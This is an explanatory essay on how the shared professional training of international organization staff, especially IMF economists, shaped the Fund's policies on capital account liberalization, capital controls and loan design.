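# Professional homogeneity of international secretariat staff and its effect on policy

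## How the training of an international organization's staff could shape its policy

The member governments of an international organization sign its founding treaty, fund it and vote in its councils, while a permanent staff, the secretariat, runs it from day to day. Some secretariats draw most of their staff from one profession. Economists dominate the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, and they have dominated the World Bank, which lends for development, for much of its history. The World Health Organization relies on people with medical and public-health training, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, relies on physicists and engineers.

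Staff who all have the same kind of training might recommend policies that a more mixed staff would not, treat some questions as settled that other professions consider open, and overlook subjects their training did not cover. Political scientists have argued about this for more than thirty years. The question also applies to the international bodies that governments are setting up to assess artificial intelligence, whose most obvious recruits are machine-learning researchers (people who design, train or test AI systems that learn from data).

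### What a secretariat does

The staff of an international organization draft its policies, and their draft very often becomes the final version, even though their formal role is to carry out what governments decide. *Professional Ties that Bind* (Chwieroth, 2014) described how this works at the IMF. An Executive Board of member countries' representatives approves every loan, but it considers only the loans that staff have designed and put before it, and it has almost never rejected or changed one. The staff's draft includes the loan's conditionality, the policy changes a government must make to receive the money. IMF guidelines dating from 1979 say that no general rule can fix the number or content of these conditions because borrowers differ too much, so staff settle them case by case.

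Staff also interpret rules. *The Politics, Power, and Pathologies of International Organizations* (Barnett and Finnemore, 1999) gave the example of the United Nations refugee agency, the UNHCR. International law protects refugees, but officials must decide who is a refugee rather than a migrant looking for work or another kind of exile, and their working definition changes the lives of thousands of people. Barnett and Finnemore regarded such classification as a form of power that an organization can hold without much money.

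Governments tolerate staff influence on policy partly because they don't know enough to do the work themselves. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a volume on expert networks in world politics, Haas (1992) pointed out that ministers facing a problem such as ozone damage may not know where their own country's interests lie until a specialist explains the problem to them. Governments also need the staff to look neutral. Lang, Wellner and Kentikelenis (2024) observed in *Biased bureaucrats and the policies of international organizations* that a secretariat under constant instruction from one government would lose the independence that gives its advice any weight. Powerful governments also often disagree with each other, which leaves the staff more discretion.

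Governments don't always reduce the staff's discretion when the staff's preferences differ from their own. According to *International Bureaucrats and the Formation of Intergovernmental Organizations* (2012), officials who help states design new organizations sometimes gain discretion even while openly opposing the states' preferences. *Delegation and Agency in International Organization* describes international organizations as bureaucracies that their political masters control to varying extents, which seems the right starting point for any particular case.

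### What professional homogeneity is

Professional homogeneity is the degree to which a staff shares the same discipline, universities or earlier careers. A staff can share one of these without the others, as when economists from sixty universities on five continents have a discipline in common but are fairly mixed in everything else.

Professional homogeneity is different from sameness of nationality. Three economists from Ghana, Chile and South Korea who took their doctorates in the same American department have nearly identical training despite their different nationalities. Nationality matters mostly as a channel for government pressure. Parízek and Stephen, in *Emerging powers want more staff in international organisations*, called staff posts a major avenue for states' informal influence. Gender is also a separate issue, since the World Bank could end its shortage of women by hiring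 only economists. Heinzel, Weaver and Jorgensen (2025), in *Bureaucratic Representation and Gender Mainstreaming in International Organizations*, argued that this shortage is one reason for the weak implementation of the Bank's gender policies.

Common training might lead staff to share a doctrine, meaning a set of policy positions that they treat as correct by default, whether or not the organization's formal rules require them. Staff with the same training can still disagree on other questions, as economists do.

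### From training to policy

Training begins to shape policy at the hiring stage. Asking for an advanced economics degree in a vacancy notice narrows the field before anyone reads an application, and people who dislike economics never apply. In *The Iron Cage Revisited*, a reprint of a 1983 article, DiMaggio and Powell (2000) described three processes that make organizations in the same field grow alike: coercive pressure from outside bodies on which they depend, mimetic pressure to copy others when nobody is sure what works, and normative isomorphism (sameness of form), which comes through the professions. Normative isomorphism is the standard term for the effect of shared training. Recruits "drawn from the same universities and filtered on a common set of attributes", they wrote in a passage that Chwieroth quotes, tend to see problems alike and approach decisions in much the same way.

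Shared training explains why organizations resemble each other, but it doesn't explain any particular policy, and organizations could resemble each other and still all be right. Understanding how training affects policy requires looking at what the training contains.

Professional courses teach facts and values together. Economics students learn that price ceilings cause shortages, and they also learn to judge policies by their efficiency. Barnett and Finnemore wrote that doctors learn to prize life, economists efficiency, and soldiers the strategic objective for which they may have to die. They suggested UN peacekeeping as a case where such habits were poorly suited to a new task. Peacekeepers were soldiers who had learned to stand between two national armies with the consent of both. When the UN sent them into civil conflicts in the 1990s, some observers thought they brought the old equipment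 and mindset with them and took a more aggressive posture than the job required.

Haas was more cautious about what a profession shares. He used the term "epistemic community" for a network of recognized experts who share principled beliefs about what is worth doing, beliefs about cause and effect, criteria for judging whether a claim is valid, and a policy project. A profession as a whole does not qualify, because its members may share causal approaches and a body of accepted knowledge but lack common normative commitments. In his example, economists in general are a profession, while Keynesians (economists who follow John Maynard Keynes) might be an epistemic community.

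This conflicts with the view of Barnett and Finnemore, who hold that professional training instils normative commitments almost by design. Both accounts may hold in a secretariat. It hires from one part of a profession, often the people who already care about its mission, and gives them a common project. Its staff could therefore have all four features on Haas's list even though the profession as a whole has only two or three.

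Training also affects which evidence staff include in their reports. Each discipline has its own standards for a proper finding, and staff tend to leave out considerations that no accepted method can measure. Barnett and Finnemore cite an observer of the World Bank who noticed that working-level staff derived development goals from their existing data-collection procedures, rather than choosing the goals first and then collecting the data they needed. Policy options are filtered in the same way. Experts who tell a minister that three of five options cannot work have greatly influenced the decision, even if the minister chooses freely between the other two.

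Promotion could also reinforce the influence of training, because senior staff judge junior staff by the standards they learned. Barnett and Finnemore, following the sociologist Max Weber, wrote that bureaucracies select and reward narrow professionals who want secure careers. The link is plausible, but they describe a general tendency of bureaucracies and give no data on who gets promoted in any secretariat.

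Finally, staff training could affect how seriously outsiders are taken. Colleagues use credentials to decide whom to listen to, and in Haas's account credentials also keep other people out of the expert group and weaken their voice in the wider debate. Guy Gran, whose work Barnett and Finnemore use, described how the World Bank's criteria for distinguishing peasants from farmers and day laborers also determined whose knowledge counted as relevant to development. Something similar can happen between officials. Chwieroth argued that IMF staff judge a borrowing government's intentions partly by its negotiators' education, and impose stricter conditions when the negotiators trained elsewhere. If staff discount the people best placed to notice a mistake, it can last a long time.

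Barnett and Finnemore called this connection probabilistic, and expected the most trouble where strong professionalism is combined with a vague mission and weak feedback about results. They also described the opposite problem at the UNHCR, where differences in outlook among staff have led to conflict. Its protection officers think like refugees' lawyers, while its regional bureaus give more weight to peace agreements and the wishes of governments, and the two have clashed over whether to send refugees home.

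### Rival explanations

If a secretariat staffed by economists recommends policies that economists like, that is weak evidence that their training shaped the recommendation, because at least four other things could have produced it.

The most serious rival explanation is that policy follows the wishes of powerful governments, whatever the staff think. Lang and colleagues adopt the political scientist Randall Stone's idea that states delegate conditionally. Staff have wide discretion in ordinary times, but a powerful member takes temporary control when its core interests are at stake. This suggests looking for the influence of training in cases that no powerful member cares about. But interference can be invisible, because staff who expect a refusal will write a draft that avoids one. The Executive Board's habit of approving everything is therefore equally consistent with independent and obedient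 staff. Governments can also force a bad policy on a secretariat by ruling out better ones. Robert Keohane, another political scientist, remarked to Barnett and Finnemore that international organizations often adopt policies because they themselves are weak. Government control is also hard to separate from the influence of training, because the finance ministries giving the instructions may employ economists from the same universities as the staff.

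The organization's leader may matter more than the staff. A new head brings new priorities and new deputies. Lang and colleagues cite work by Copelovitch and Rickard, who found that the IMF demanded more market-liberalizing reforms under right-leaning managing directors. If a policy reverses within a year of a new leader taking over, while nearly all the staff stay in their posts, the reversal is hard to attribute to the staff's training.

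Legal mandate is the explanation that people most easily forget. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development is mandated to promote private enterprise, so an official there who recommends privatization may just be following the mandate, and an agronomist in the same job would have to recommend something similar. Mandates rarely settle everything, though. The IMF's founding articles, as Barnett and Finnemore read them, assign it the task of bringing less-developed economies into the world economy. In practice, they wrote, this has meant teaching those countries how to be market economies. Staff have to interpret the assigned task to arrive at that practice.

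Finally, staff have interests of their own. The economist William Niskanen proposed that bureaucracies seek larger budgets and more territory. Barnett and Finnemore thought this hypothesis had held up poorly and pointed to officials at NATO and the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe who opposed the expansion of their own organizations. At the IMF, self-interest could make staff either stricter or more lenient. Heavy demand for loans lets staff gain influence through stricter conditions, according to the literature that Chwieroth reviews, while a review of the Fund's finances gives them a reason to lend quickly on easy terms and so press governments for more money. Because self-interest can explain both strictness and leniency, it will fit almost any lending record unless the researcher specifies in advance when to expect each.

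If shared training shapes policy, policy should vary between officials with different training, even when they work under the same rules, the same leader and the same governments. It should also change slowly, as one generation of staff replaces another.

### Degrees and beliefs

Researchers testing this cannot look up what officials believe, so they use officials' university degrees as a rough proxy. Some people complete a doctoral program without accepting its outlook, as Chwieroth concedes. Disciplines also contain rival schools of thought and change over time, so an economist who qualified in 1975 learned different things from one who qualified in 2005. Lang and colleagues followed 835 IMF mission chiefs (the officials with primary responsibility for one member country) across their postings and found lasting left- and right-leaning differences within a single, highly educated staff.

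Random noise of this kind tends to hide a real effect of belief. But degrees are also correlated with factors such as family wealth, fluent English and useful friends, which could create an apparent effect even if training had none.

Even a perfect measure of belief would not show where the belief came from. A selection effect means that people who already held the belief chose the training or the job, or that an employer chose them because of it. A training effect means that the course changed what they think or decide. Socialization means that working inside the organization changed them. An IMF economist who favors open markets, for example, may have chosen economics because she already liked markets, picked up the view in graduate school, or absorbed it from colleagues over ten years at the Fund. A survey comparing her with a lawyer at the Fund cannot show which of these happened.

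If long-serving staff hold the organization's views more firmly than new arrivals, the organization may have persuaded them, or the doubters may have left, so following staff over time is less informative than it seems. Lang and colleagues found no significant evidence that socialization inside the IMF changes its mission chiefs' leanings, which counts somewhat against persuasion there. Chwieroth responds to the selection problem by arguing that even people who chose a program for its outlook probably came out of it more convinced. This is likely, but Chwieroth does not measure it.

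The distinction matters most for efforts to change what staff believe. If they learn their beliefs in their courses, different courses would help. If the beliefs come from selection, a new curriculum would have little effect, though new recruitment rules might have a large one. If staff acquire the beliefs on the job, even a more varied group of recruits will think much like existing staff within a few years.

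### A worked example of shared error

Even when colleagues are all competent, it matters if they think alike, and the clearest reason is statistical. Suppose 100 staff members each estimate a country's economic growth for next year. The estimates are right on average, and the error in each has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. If the errors are independent, they largely cancel, and the average of all 100 estimates has a standard deviation of only 0.2 points.

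Now let the errors be correlated, because everyone learned the same model. Write σ² for the variance of each error and r for the correlation between any two. The variance of the average of n estimates is then σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. The average of m independent estimates has variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the number of independent judgments that the group is really worth:

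m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 100 and r = 0.3, m is 100/30.7, or about 3.3. The typical error of the average rises to about 1.1 points, more than five times what it was. Hiring more people of the same kind hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which is also about 3.3. With only ten staff members, m is already 2.7.

Suppose the same 100 people were split evenly between two professions, with r still 0.3 within each and no correlation between the errors of one profession and those of the other. Each group of 50 would be equivalent to 50/15.7, or about 3.2, independent judgments. Averaging the two groups would give the equivalent of about 6.4, nearly twice as many as when all 100 share one profession, and the typical error would fall to 0.8 points.

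A small minority of outsiders adds much less information if its views count only in proportion to its numbers, so its benefit depends heavily on whether others listen to it. With 90 economists and 10 others, a simple average of everyone's judgments is as informative as about 4.0 independent judgments. Weighting each group by the information it carries raises the figure to about 6.0, because the ten are equivalent to 2.7 independent judgments and the ninety to only 3.2.

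The assumptions are generous. All 100 people are treated as equally accurate, but real recruits from a second profession might be less accurate and so add less. The figure of 0.3 is illustrative and isn't based on any measurement. Two professions probably rarely make entirely unrelated errors, because their members read the same newspapers and often work from the same files. Secretariats also don't average their staff's judgments. One official writes a draft and others comment on it, so a single person's error can account for far more than a hundredth of the result.

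The calculation also leaves out any error that everyone shares. If the country's government has inflated its statistics, and both economists and lawyers rely on them, all 100 estimates may be a point too high. Averaging does not remove this error, and the close agreement between the two professions will make the wrong number look more reliable than it is.

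## IMF economists and the freeing of capital flows

The IMF's founding treaty, the Articles of Agreement, lets governments use capital controls, which are limits on moving money into or out of a country for investment or lending. That permission has hardly changed since 1945. But in the 1980s and 1990s, many of the Fund's staff came to see controls as a mistake and encouraged governments to remove them, a policy called capital account liberalization. Chwieroth (2010), in *Capital ideas*, wrote that the staff came to reject controls while the Fund still officially accepted them.

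The IMF's legal mandate can't explain its economists' support for freeing capital flows, because its treaty favored letting members control them. John Maynard Keynes and Harry Dexter White, who planned the Fund for Britain and the United States, thought unrestricted capital movements would undermine both stable exchange rates and liberal trade. Article VI recognizes members' right to control capital movements and lets the Fund ask a borrower to impose controls when IMF money would otherwise pay for a large outflow. In 1956 the Executive Board ruled that members could regulate capital movements "for any reason". Takagi and Chelsky (2005) recount this history in *The IMF's Approach to Capital Account Liberalization*, an evaluation for the Fund's Independent Evaluation Office (IEO). The strongest text they found in support of a mandate to free capital flows was a preamble from the 1970s, which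 describes the monetary system as a framework for exchanging goods, services and capital. The Fund's lawyers read that as a purpose of the system, and not necessarily of the IMF.

### How the staff changed their minds

Chwieroth attributes the change to five processes: professionalization, recruitment, adaptation, learning and entrepreneurship. Professionalization happens before economists join the Fund, when graduate programs teach them which policies are sensible. In 1946 the economist Arthur Bloomfield called the case for capital controls a "highly respectable doctrine, in academic and banking circles alike". Someone who took a doctorate soon afterwards would probably have learned it, while a student thirty years later, in a department with more confidence in markets, would have learned that controls keep savings from going where they earn most and stop people from spreading their risks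 across countries.

The Fund recruited these younger economists by continuing to hire from leading departments as the teaching there changed. Its doctrine could therefore change without anyone intending it.

Adaptation means changing what one does when circumstances change, without rethinking the reasons. Many developing countries could not borrow abroad after the debt crisis of the 1980s, so Fund staff worked on how to bring foreign money back, and they came to welcome almost any rule change that increased the flow. Learning means revising beliefs about cause and effect. Two Fund economists, Donald Mathieson and Liliana Rojas-Suarez, wrote in 1993 that a growing body of evidence showed investors often evading capital controls. If that was right, controls could not serve the purpose that the older theory gave them.

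Manuel Guitián, who directed the Fund's Monetary and Exchange Affairs Department, is the clearest example of an entrepreneur, in the sense of an individual who takes up an idea and wins over colleagues. He argued for rapid liberalization in a 1992 conference paper, which the conference volume's editor later described as one of the first to express the Fund's new view.

Chwieroth's 2008 article *Normative change from within* attributes the staff's initial conversion mainly to recruitment, adaptation and learning, at a time when governments left the staff a good deal of discretion. It dates the start of the shift to the mid-1980s, before either management or member states were actively encouraging it. Entrepreneurship became important later, once the staff began to argue about how to apply the new idea.

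The weakness of this explanation is that the five processes cover nearly every way a group can change its mind. A slow change would fit recruitment, and a fast one would fit learning. Researchers can test the explanation only if they separate the processes that require new staff from those that can change the views of existing staff.

### Measuring the influence of training

Chwieroth (2007), in *Testing and measuring the role of ideas*, addressed two problems, which he called "how much" and "how to". The first is determining how much of a policy change an idea caused, which is much harder than showing that the idea was present when the policy changed. He recommended statistical methods for this. The second is finding something countable to represent the idea, for which he proposed a new indicator that infers officials' beliefs from their organizational backgrounds. He then applied both the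 methods and the indicator to the spread within the IMF of neoliberal ideas about capital controls, meaning ideas that favor markets over government restrictions.

Hindsight can distort interviews, but it does not change records of officials' training. After the Asian financial crisis of 1997, an official who had pressed for fast liberalization in 1995 had good reason to remember being more careful than she was. Training also comes before the job, so the Fund's later policy cannot have caused it, although a selection effect is still possible.

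Timing is a bigger problem, because Chwieroth's count of Fund economists trained in market-oriented departments covers 1970 to 1998, when world capital flows grew enormously and most rich countries abolished their own controls. Any two things that rise together for three decades will be strongly correlated. With only one IMF to observe, statistical analysis can do little to separate the effect of the economists' training from the effects of these wider changes.

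It is still right to focus on particular departments rather than on economists in general, because economists never agreed about capital flows. A 1997 study found that countries with freer capital movement grew faster, but studies from 1995 and 1998 found no such relationship. Joseph Stiglitz argued that investors in foreign markets often know too little for free movement to send money to the right places. Pierre-Olivier Gourinchas and Olivier Jeanne later estimated that a typical developing country moving from complete financial isolation to perfect openness would gain about a 1 percent permanent rise in consumption. Barry Eichengreen, whom Takagi and Chelsky cite, remarked on how certain supporters of liberalization had become before there was definitive evidence. An economics degree alone therefore could not have produced the staff's doctrine, and if training did produce it, that training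 must have been narrower.

### Gradualists and the big bang

Staff who agreed that capital should eventually move freely disagreed about how to bring that about. Chwieroth calls the two camps "gradualists" and supporters of the "big bang".

Guitián belonged to the big-bang camp. Its members thought that foreign investors would discipline weak banks and careless finance ministries by taking their money elsewhere, so opening up early would speed up the other reforms. They also argued, on political grounds, that slow reform gives the people who profit from controls time to organize against it. And if controls leaked anyway, they reasoned, keeping them would distort the economy without protecting it.

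The gradualists worried about the order of reforms. Suppose a bank borrows $100 million abroad for three months and lends the money at home, in local currency, for five years. If the foreign lenders refuse to renew and the currency then loses half its value, the bank must immediately repay a debt that has doubled in local currency. Supervisors might stop the bank from taking that gamble, but only if the country has established good bank supervision before opening its capital account. This argument also came from economists. Ronald McKinnon and Sebastian Edwards had developed it in the early 1980s from the experience of Argentina, Chile and Uruguay, and they recommended stabilizing the economy and freeing trade and domestic finance before opening to foreign capital.

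The Fund's *World Economic Outlook* for October 1992 advised countries with uncompetitive banks to finish domestic financial reform before liberalizing capital flows, but also advocated rapid progress on all fronts. By October 1995 the *Outlook* was recommending that countries admit direct investment and trade finance before short-term money.

IMF economists disagreed considerably about how fast to free capital flows, but much less about the goal itself. Their shared training may explain this. Staff writing about the world economy consistently favored liberalization from 1990 to 2003, and even in 1998, with Asia in recession, they warned countries against "turning the clock back".

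### The attempt to change the treaty

In the mid-1990s the Fund's management tried to amend the Articles to match what the staff already believed. The amendment would have added the liberalization of capital movements to the Fund's purposes and given the Fund jurisdiction, so that members would need its approval to restrict certain kinds of capital movement. Article VI, which gives members the right to impose controls, would have needed rewriting.

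Governments discussed the proposed amendment intensively in 1996 and 1997. The great majority of industrial countries favored it. Many developing countries were guarded because they thought controls might help when their currencies came under pressure. A promise of transitional arrangements did not fully reassure them. By the summer of 1997, most members of the Executive Board had agreed to leave out inward direct investment because it was politically sensitive. In September, the ministers who set the Fund's political direction met in Hong Kong and asked the Board to give the amendment high priority.

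Thailand had floated its currency two months earlier, and the crisis was spreading through Asia. Policymakers who had talked mostly about the benefits of liberalization began to think about its risks. Some influential members of the US Congress also objected to giving the IMF more authority while it was asking for more money. Management never formally withdrew the idea, but by the spring of 1999 the idea clearly lacked the votes. The Legal Department wrote another paper on the subject that September, but the Board never discussed it.

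The episode helps separate the influence of governments from that of staff. Changing the treaty required governments' approval, and they blocked the change. The staff's doctrine had never depended on the treaty. In December 1995, well before the ministers met in Hong Kong, two department directors sent colleagues a note on how to "promote more actively capital account liberalization". They acknowledged in the note that temporary controls could sometimes give a government breathing room.

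### Wall Street, Washington and Paris

Many critics thought the staff's training was irrelevant. Jagdish Bhagwati, a trade economist, argued in 1998 that a "Wall Street–Treasury complex" had spread the belief in free capital movement. In his account, banks wanted new markets, and like-minded people moved between the banks, the US Treasury and the international institutions. Robert Wade and Frank Veneroso added the IMF to the complex's name that same year. The theory is partly about government control, but also about professional homogeneity, which includes shared careers in finance.

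The theory's claim about Wall Street has held up worse than its claim about the Treasury. *The IMF and the Liberalization of Capital Flows* (Joyce and Noy 2005) reviews the competing histories. Several scholars connect the Fund's position to the Clinton administration, which believed in open markets and, according to Bradford DeLong and Eichengreen, hoped that faster liberalization would force countries to improve their regulation. But the political economist Rawi Abdelal found through archival research that American banks and their international association were much less enthusiastic than the administration, which would be odd if the industry had captured the Fund.

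Abdelal emphasizes the role of European governments and the IMF's leadership. In his book *Capital Rules* (2007), he argued that European officials, many of them French, wrote free capital movement into the rules of the European Community and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries. Michel Camdessus, a former governor of the French central bank, then championed the same cause while he was managing director of the IMF. According to Joyce and Noy's summary of Abdelal's earlier work, the IMF's new position on capital flows came from its management, with American and British support. Chwieroth, by contrast, thinks the US Treasury was at best indifferent.

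These accounts conflict less than they seem to if they describe different years. Chwieroth's evidence is strongest for the mid-1980s, before Camdessus became managing director in 1987 and well before the Clinton administration. Abdelal's is strongest for the amendment, which needed support from the managing director and friendly governments. A leader can change a staff's doctrine more easily if half the staff already agree with him, so Camdessus's success is not really evidence against the importance of training.

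In the IMF's *Staff Response to the Evaluation by the Independent Evaluation Office* (2005), the staff complained that the evaluation did not do justice to the external forces that had promoted liberalization. Their complaint is weaker evidence because they were answering criticism, but external forces did exist. South Korea, for example, drew up its liberalization plan to join the OECD.

### What staff told governments

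Even if the staff believed in liberalization, they may have done little to promote it. To check this, Takagi and Chelsky read the Fund's country documents, including confidential ones. Their main sample was 27 emerging economies from 1990 to 2002.

The evaluators found no case in the sample where the Fund had made liberalization a formal condition of a loan, which its lawyers said it could not do. Outside the sample, a 2001 program for Lesotho did contain such a condition, and the evaluators could not find out why. Governments did often mention liberalization in the letters setting out their own policy plans. They mostly liberalized for their own reasons, such as joining the OECD or the European Union or attracting investors. The Fund encouraged them and sometimes acted as a "cheerleader", but the evaluators saw no sign that it had pushed governments to go faster than they wanted.

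IMF staff still sometimes encouraged countries fairly strongly to free capital flows. They told Israel in 1991 to remove its capital controls faster and "urged" Thailand in 1992 to drop its remaining limits on outflows. They mostly recommended that Korea liberalize faster, and they underestimated the danger of short-term borrowing by badly regulated financial firms there.

The evaluators also recorded, for each country and year, whether staff who discussed liberalization mentioned sequencing, the order of reforms. The totals indicate how the advice changed.

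| Years | Country-years in which staff discussed liberalization | Of these, staff mentioned sequencing |
|---|---|---|
| 1990–1993 | 21 | 3 |
| 1994–1997 | 24 | 16 |
| 1998–2002 | 25 | 21 |

In these figures, most of the Fund's move toward caution came around the time of Mexico's crisis of 1994–95, before the Asian crisis that is usually given as the reason for it. Mentioning sequencing is only weak evidence of caution, however. Takagi and Chelsky thought that staff had known about the risks from the start of the 1990s but seldom turned that knowledge into practical advice on what to do first.

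Fund staff were less doctrinaire about temporary controls than their critics supposed. They did not initially object in five of eight countries that restricted inflows in the 1990s or in 2000. Chile is the best documented of these. From 1991 it required foreign lenders to deposit a share of their money, at first 20 percent, with the central bank at no interest, which made short-term lending unattractive. Staff accepted this in 1992, but by late 1994 they were advising strongly against any tightening, and in 1996 they wanted Chile to abolish the requirement. They softened again when research began to suggest that it had lengthened the maturity of foreign lending. Staff changed their position more quickly on Malaysia, which imposed controls on outflows in September 1998. They at first wanted most of the controls removed, but within a year they recognized that Malaysia had administered them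 effectively and made good use of the time.

Advice varied between similar countries in ways that the evaluators often could not explain by the countries' circumstances. They attributed much of this variation to the discretion of individual staff members, who had no official policy to follow. This fits poorly with a strong version of the training hypothesis, because common training should have the most influence when staff rely on their professional judgment.

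The sample may understate the Fund's influence, as Takagi and Chelsky acknowledge. Emerging economies could borrow from private lenders, while poorer countries that depended on the IMF had less room to ignore it. Joyce and Noy studied a broader group of 53 developing and emerging economies from 1982 to 1998. After controlling for trade, debt, corruption and several other factors, they found that countries with IMF programs were significantly more likely to have open capital accounts in the 1990s, but not in the 1980s. The result weakened when they tried to rule out the possibility that countries already planning to liberalize were more likely to seek IMF programs.

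Joyce and Noy also compared countries' finances before they opened to capital flows. In the year before liberalizing, countries that did so under an IMF program had current account deficits averaging 5.5 percent of national income, against 2.6 percent for those that liberalized without one. Their foreign reserves covered 2.5 months of imports, against 4.2 months for the others. These figures give some support to the charge that the Fund encouraged countries to open too early, although the countries' finances improved in the year they opened. Joyce and Noy found no evidence that countries had liberalized against their will.

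The conclusion that governments acted on their own does not rule out the training hypothesis, because their advisers were often economists with the same education as the Fund's staff. An IMF official and a finance minister with that shared education could agree at their first meeting without either having pressured the other. Chwieroth's *Neoliberal economists and capital account liberalization in emerging markets* (2007) examines the role of these economists with data on 29 countries from 1977 to 1999. The analysis allows for the possibility that governments appointed such economists because they had already decided to liberalize or wanted to reassure investors. Comparing 29 governments gives a better statistical test than studying the Fund alone.

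The evaluation found that staff wrote a great deal about what countries receiving capital should do, such as tightening their budgets and letting their currencies move, but little about whether rich countries should regulate the investors who sent the money. Staff analyzed the source of the flows more closely after the Asian crisis, yet they still gave most of their policy advice to the recipients. A professional blind spot created by shared training could explain this pattern, but a wish to avoid objections from the sending countries, which are the Fund's most powerful members, would explain it equally well.

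### The return of capital controls

After the Asian crisis, IMF staff developed an approach they called "integrated", which treated liberalization as part of a larger program of economic and financial reform. Most staff accepted it, although the Board never formally endorsed it. A group of Asian experts called it "unnecessarily complex" because it listed nearly every reform a country might need but set no order for them.

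The larger change followed the global financial crisis. Moschella, who traced the Fund's thinking on capital controls from 2007, contrasted it with the predominant view of the 1990s that countries should not use controls to manage inflows. In 2008 the Fund accepted controls in Iceland, whose banks had collapsed. In February 2010 Jonathan Ostry and colleagues in its Research Department published a staff note arguing that controls on inflows could be a legitimate tool in some conditions, for instance when the currency was not undervalued and the country had enough reserves. They also reported that countries with such controls before the crisis had tended to avoid the worst falls in output.

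The Board adopted a formal policy, the "institutional view", in November 2012. *Deciphering the Review of the IMF's Institutional View on Capital Flows* (Singh 2022) notes that guidance for staff followed in 2013 and 2015. The policy calls controls "capital flow management measures". Governments may use them when money is entering in very large amounts, or leaving so fast that it threatens a crisis, but not as a substitute for adjusting their budgets or exchange rates. In the 1990s staff had argued about how fast countries should liberalize. The 2012 policy, according to the IMF's *Capital flows* page, acknowledges that full liberalization is not an appropriate goal for all countries at all times.

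In 2020 the IEO evaluated the Fund's advice again. The Bretton Woods Project, a group that monitors the Fund, reports in *IMF capital control review a missed opportunity to support a just* (2022) that the IEO suggested letting countries use controls before a surge and keep them for longer. The Board partly agreed in March 2022. Countries may now restrict inflows in advance if existing debts make them vulnerable, for example because companies have borrowed heavily in foreign currency. IMF (2022) explained that much lending now bypasses banks, so rules for banks alone may not contain the risk.

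The IMF's *Review of The Institutional View on The Liberalization and Management of Capital* (2022) reaffirmed the basic position that capital flows are desirable and that controls should not replace necessary economic adjustment. Kevin Gallagher of Boston University welcomed the change on inflows but told the Bretton Woods Project that the Fund still neglected capital flight and failed to address regulation at "both ends", in the countries money comes from as well as those it goes to. Takagi and Chelsky had made nearly the same complaint seventeen years earlier.

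### New staff or new economics?

If a doctrine depends on how staff were trained, it should change only as new staff replace old, and the reversal tests this in a way the original change could not.

Suppose, for illustration, that 6 percent of the Fund's staff leave each year and recruits replace them. After 15 years, roughly the period from the mid-1980s to the end of the 1990s, about 40 percent of the original staff would remain (0.94 to the power of 15). The other 60 percent would be new, enough to change the Fund's outlook by themselves. Over the five years from 2007 to 2012, however, newcomers would make up only 27 percent of the staff. Even if all of them had arrived in favor of capital controls, a change in outlook would have required most of the staff to change their minds or at least stop objecting.

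Recruitment could therefore explain much of the first change but probably not the second. Ostry's career also suggests this. He had been at the Fund since the late 1980s, and his doctorate was from the University of Chicago, the department most people associate with free markets. The Fund also continued to rely on general-purpose economists. A background paper by the IMF Independent Evaluation Office, with promotion figures for 2012 to 2021, still uses the staffing category "fungible macroeconomists", meaning economists whom the Fund can move between posts. This is only weak evidence of continuity, because the people in the category may have changed, for example in where they studied.

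Academic economics did change. Around 2010 several theorists, among them Jeanne and Anton Korinek, described foreign borrowing as a kind of pollution. A company that borrows in dollars considers its own risk of default, but it ignores that in a crisis it will have to sell assets along with everyone else, which pushes down prices and the currency and makes other borrowers worse off. Economists call this side effect an externality, and their usual remedy is a tax. A control on inflows works much like a tax on risky borrowing, so an economist could accept the argument without giving up anything learned in graduate school. *The Professional Politics of the Austerity Debate* (Ban 2019) also connects changes in IMF economists' thinking on fiscal policy to shifts in elite academic economics.

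Fund economists did some of the research themselves, so the staff did not simply follow the economics discipline. The IMF's *The Chair's Summing Up* (2022) records that in 2012 the Board already envisaged revising the policy in light of research and experience.

Here too, governments and leaders are rival explanations. Brazil and other emerging economies were restricting inflows at the time and had more influence than in the 1990s, and a crisis that began in the United States had made it harder for Washington to press other countries to open their financial systems. Dominique Strauss-Kahn, managing director from 2007 to 2011, was more open to controls than Camdessus had been. Breen, in a chapter for the *Oxford Handbook* on the IMF, thinks the Fund is probably not committed to a single school of economic thought, but finds it still unclear how its views change. Academic research seems to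 me the most likely main cause only in the sense that it explains the form of the new policy, with its focus on risky inflows and its continued unease about controls on outflows. Political pressure may well explain the timing.

The two explanations imply different ways to improve the Fund's advice. If new people had brought the new doctrine, correcting a mistaken consensus would mean recruiting from different departments, which would take a decade or more. If existing staff changed their minds because views within economics had changed, a homogeneous staff can correct itself fairly quickly, but only after other economists have produced an argument it accepts. Chile introduced its deposit requirement in 1991, and evidence that it lengthened the maturity of loans began to appear in 1996. The Fund took until 2012 to adopt a policy that clearly allowed such measures, and until 2022 to allow them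 before a surge began.

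## Staff training and the terms of IMF loans

Loan conditions are easier to study than the IMF's advice on capital controls, which governments could ignore and which is hard to count. The Fund writes its conditions down, and a borrower that breaks the binding ones can lose access to the money. Hundreds of IMF officials have negotiated thousands of these conditions, so researchers can compare officials with different training who worked under the same rules in the same years.

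### How a loan is designed

A government asks the IMF for a loan when it is running short of foreign currency to pay for imports and debts. The request goes to the Fund's area department for that region, where the mission chief for the country leads a small team that designs the program. Mission chiefs typically keep a country for two or three years before moving to another. *The silent revolution* (Chwieroth, 2012) describes the steps that follow.

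1. The team writes a briefing paper proposing the size of the loan and the main policy changes. Other departments comment on it, and the IMF's management approves it.
2. The team travels to the borrower's capital and negotiates. The government puts the agreed policies into a letter of intent.
3. The team writes a report for the Executive Board. Other departments check it, often critically, and management then sends it to the Board for approval.

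Board members see neither the briefing paper nor the team's reports on the negotiations, so they have little chance to change a program before the borrowing government has agreed to it. They can mostly just ask staff to do something different next time. Powerful governments sometimes get around this by talking informally to staff or management during the negotiations.

Staff also largely determine how much money a country gets. In the period that most of this research covers, the rules ordinarily capped a country's total borrowing at 300 percent of its quota, which is its financial subscription to the Fund. Within that cap, the amount depended on staff's estimate of how much foreign currency the country would lack. To make that estimate, staff had to forecast whether the government would keep its promises and whether private lenders would return, neither of which a formula can predict.

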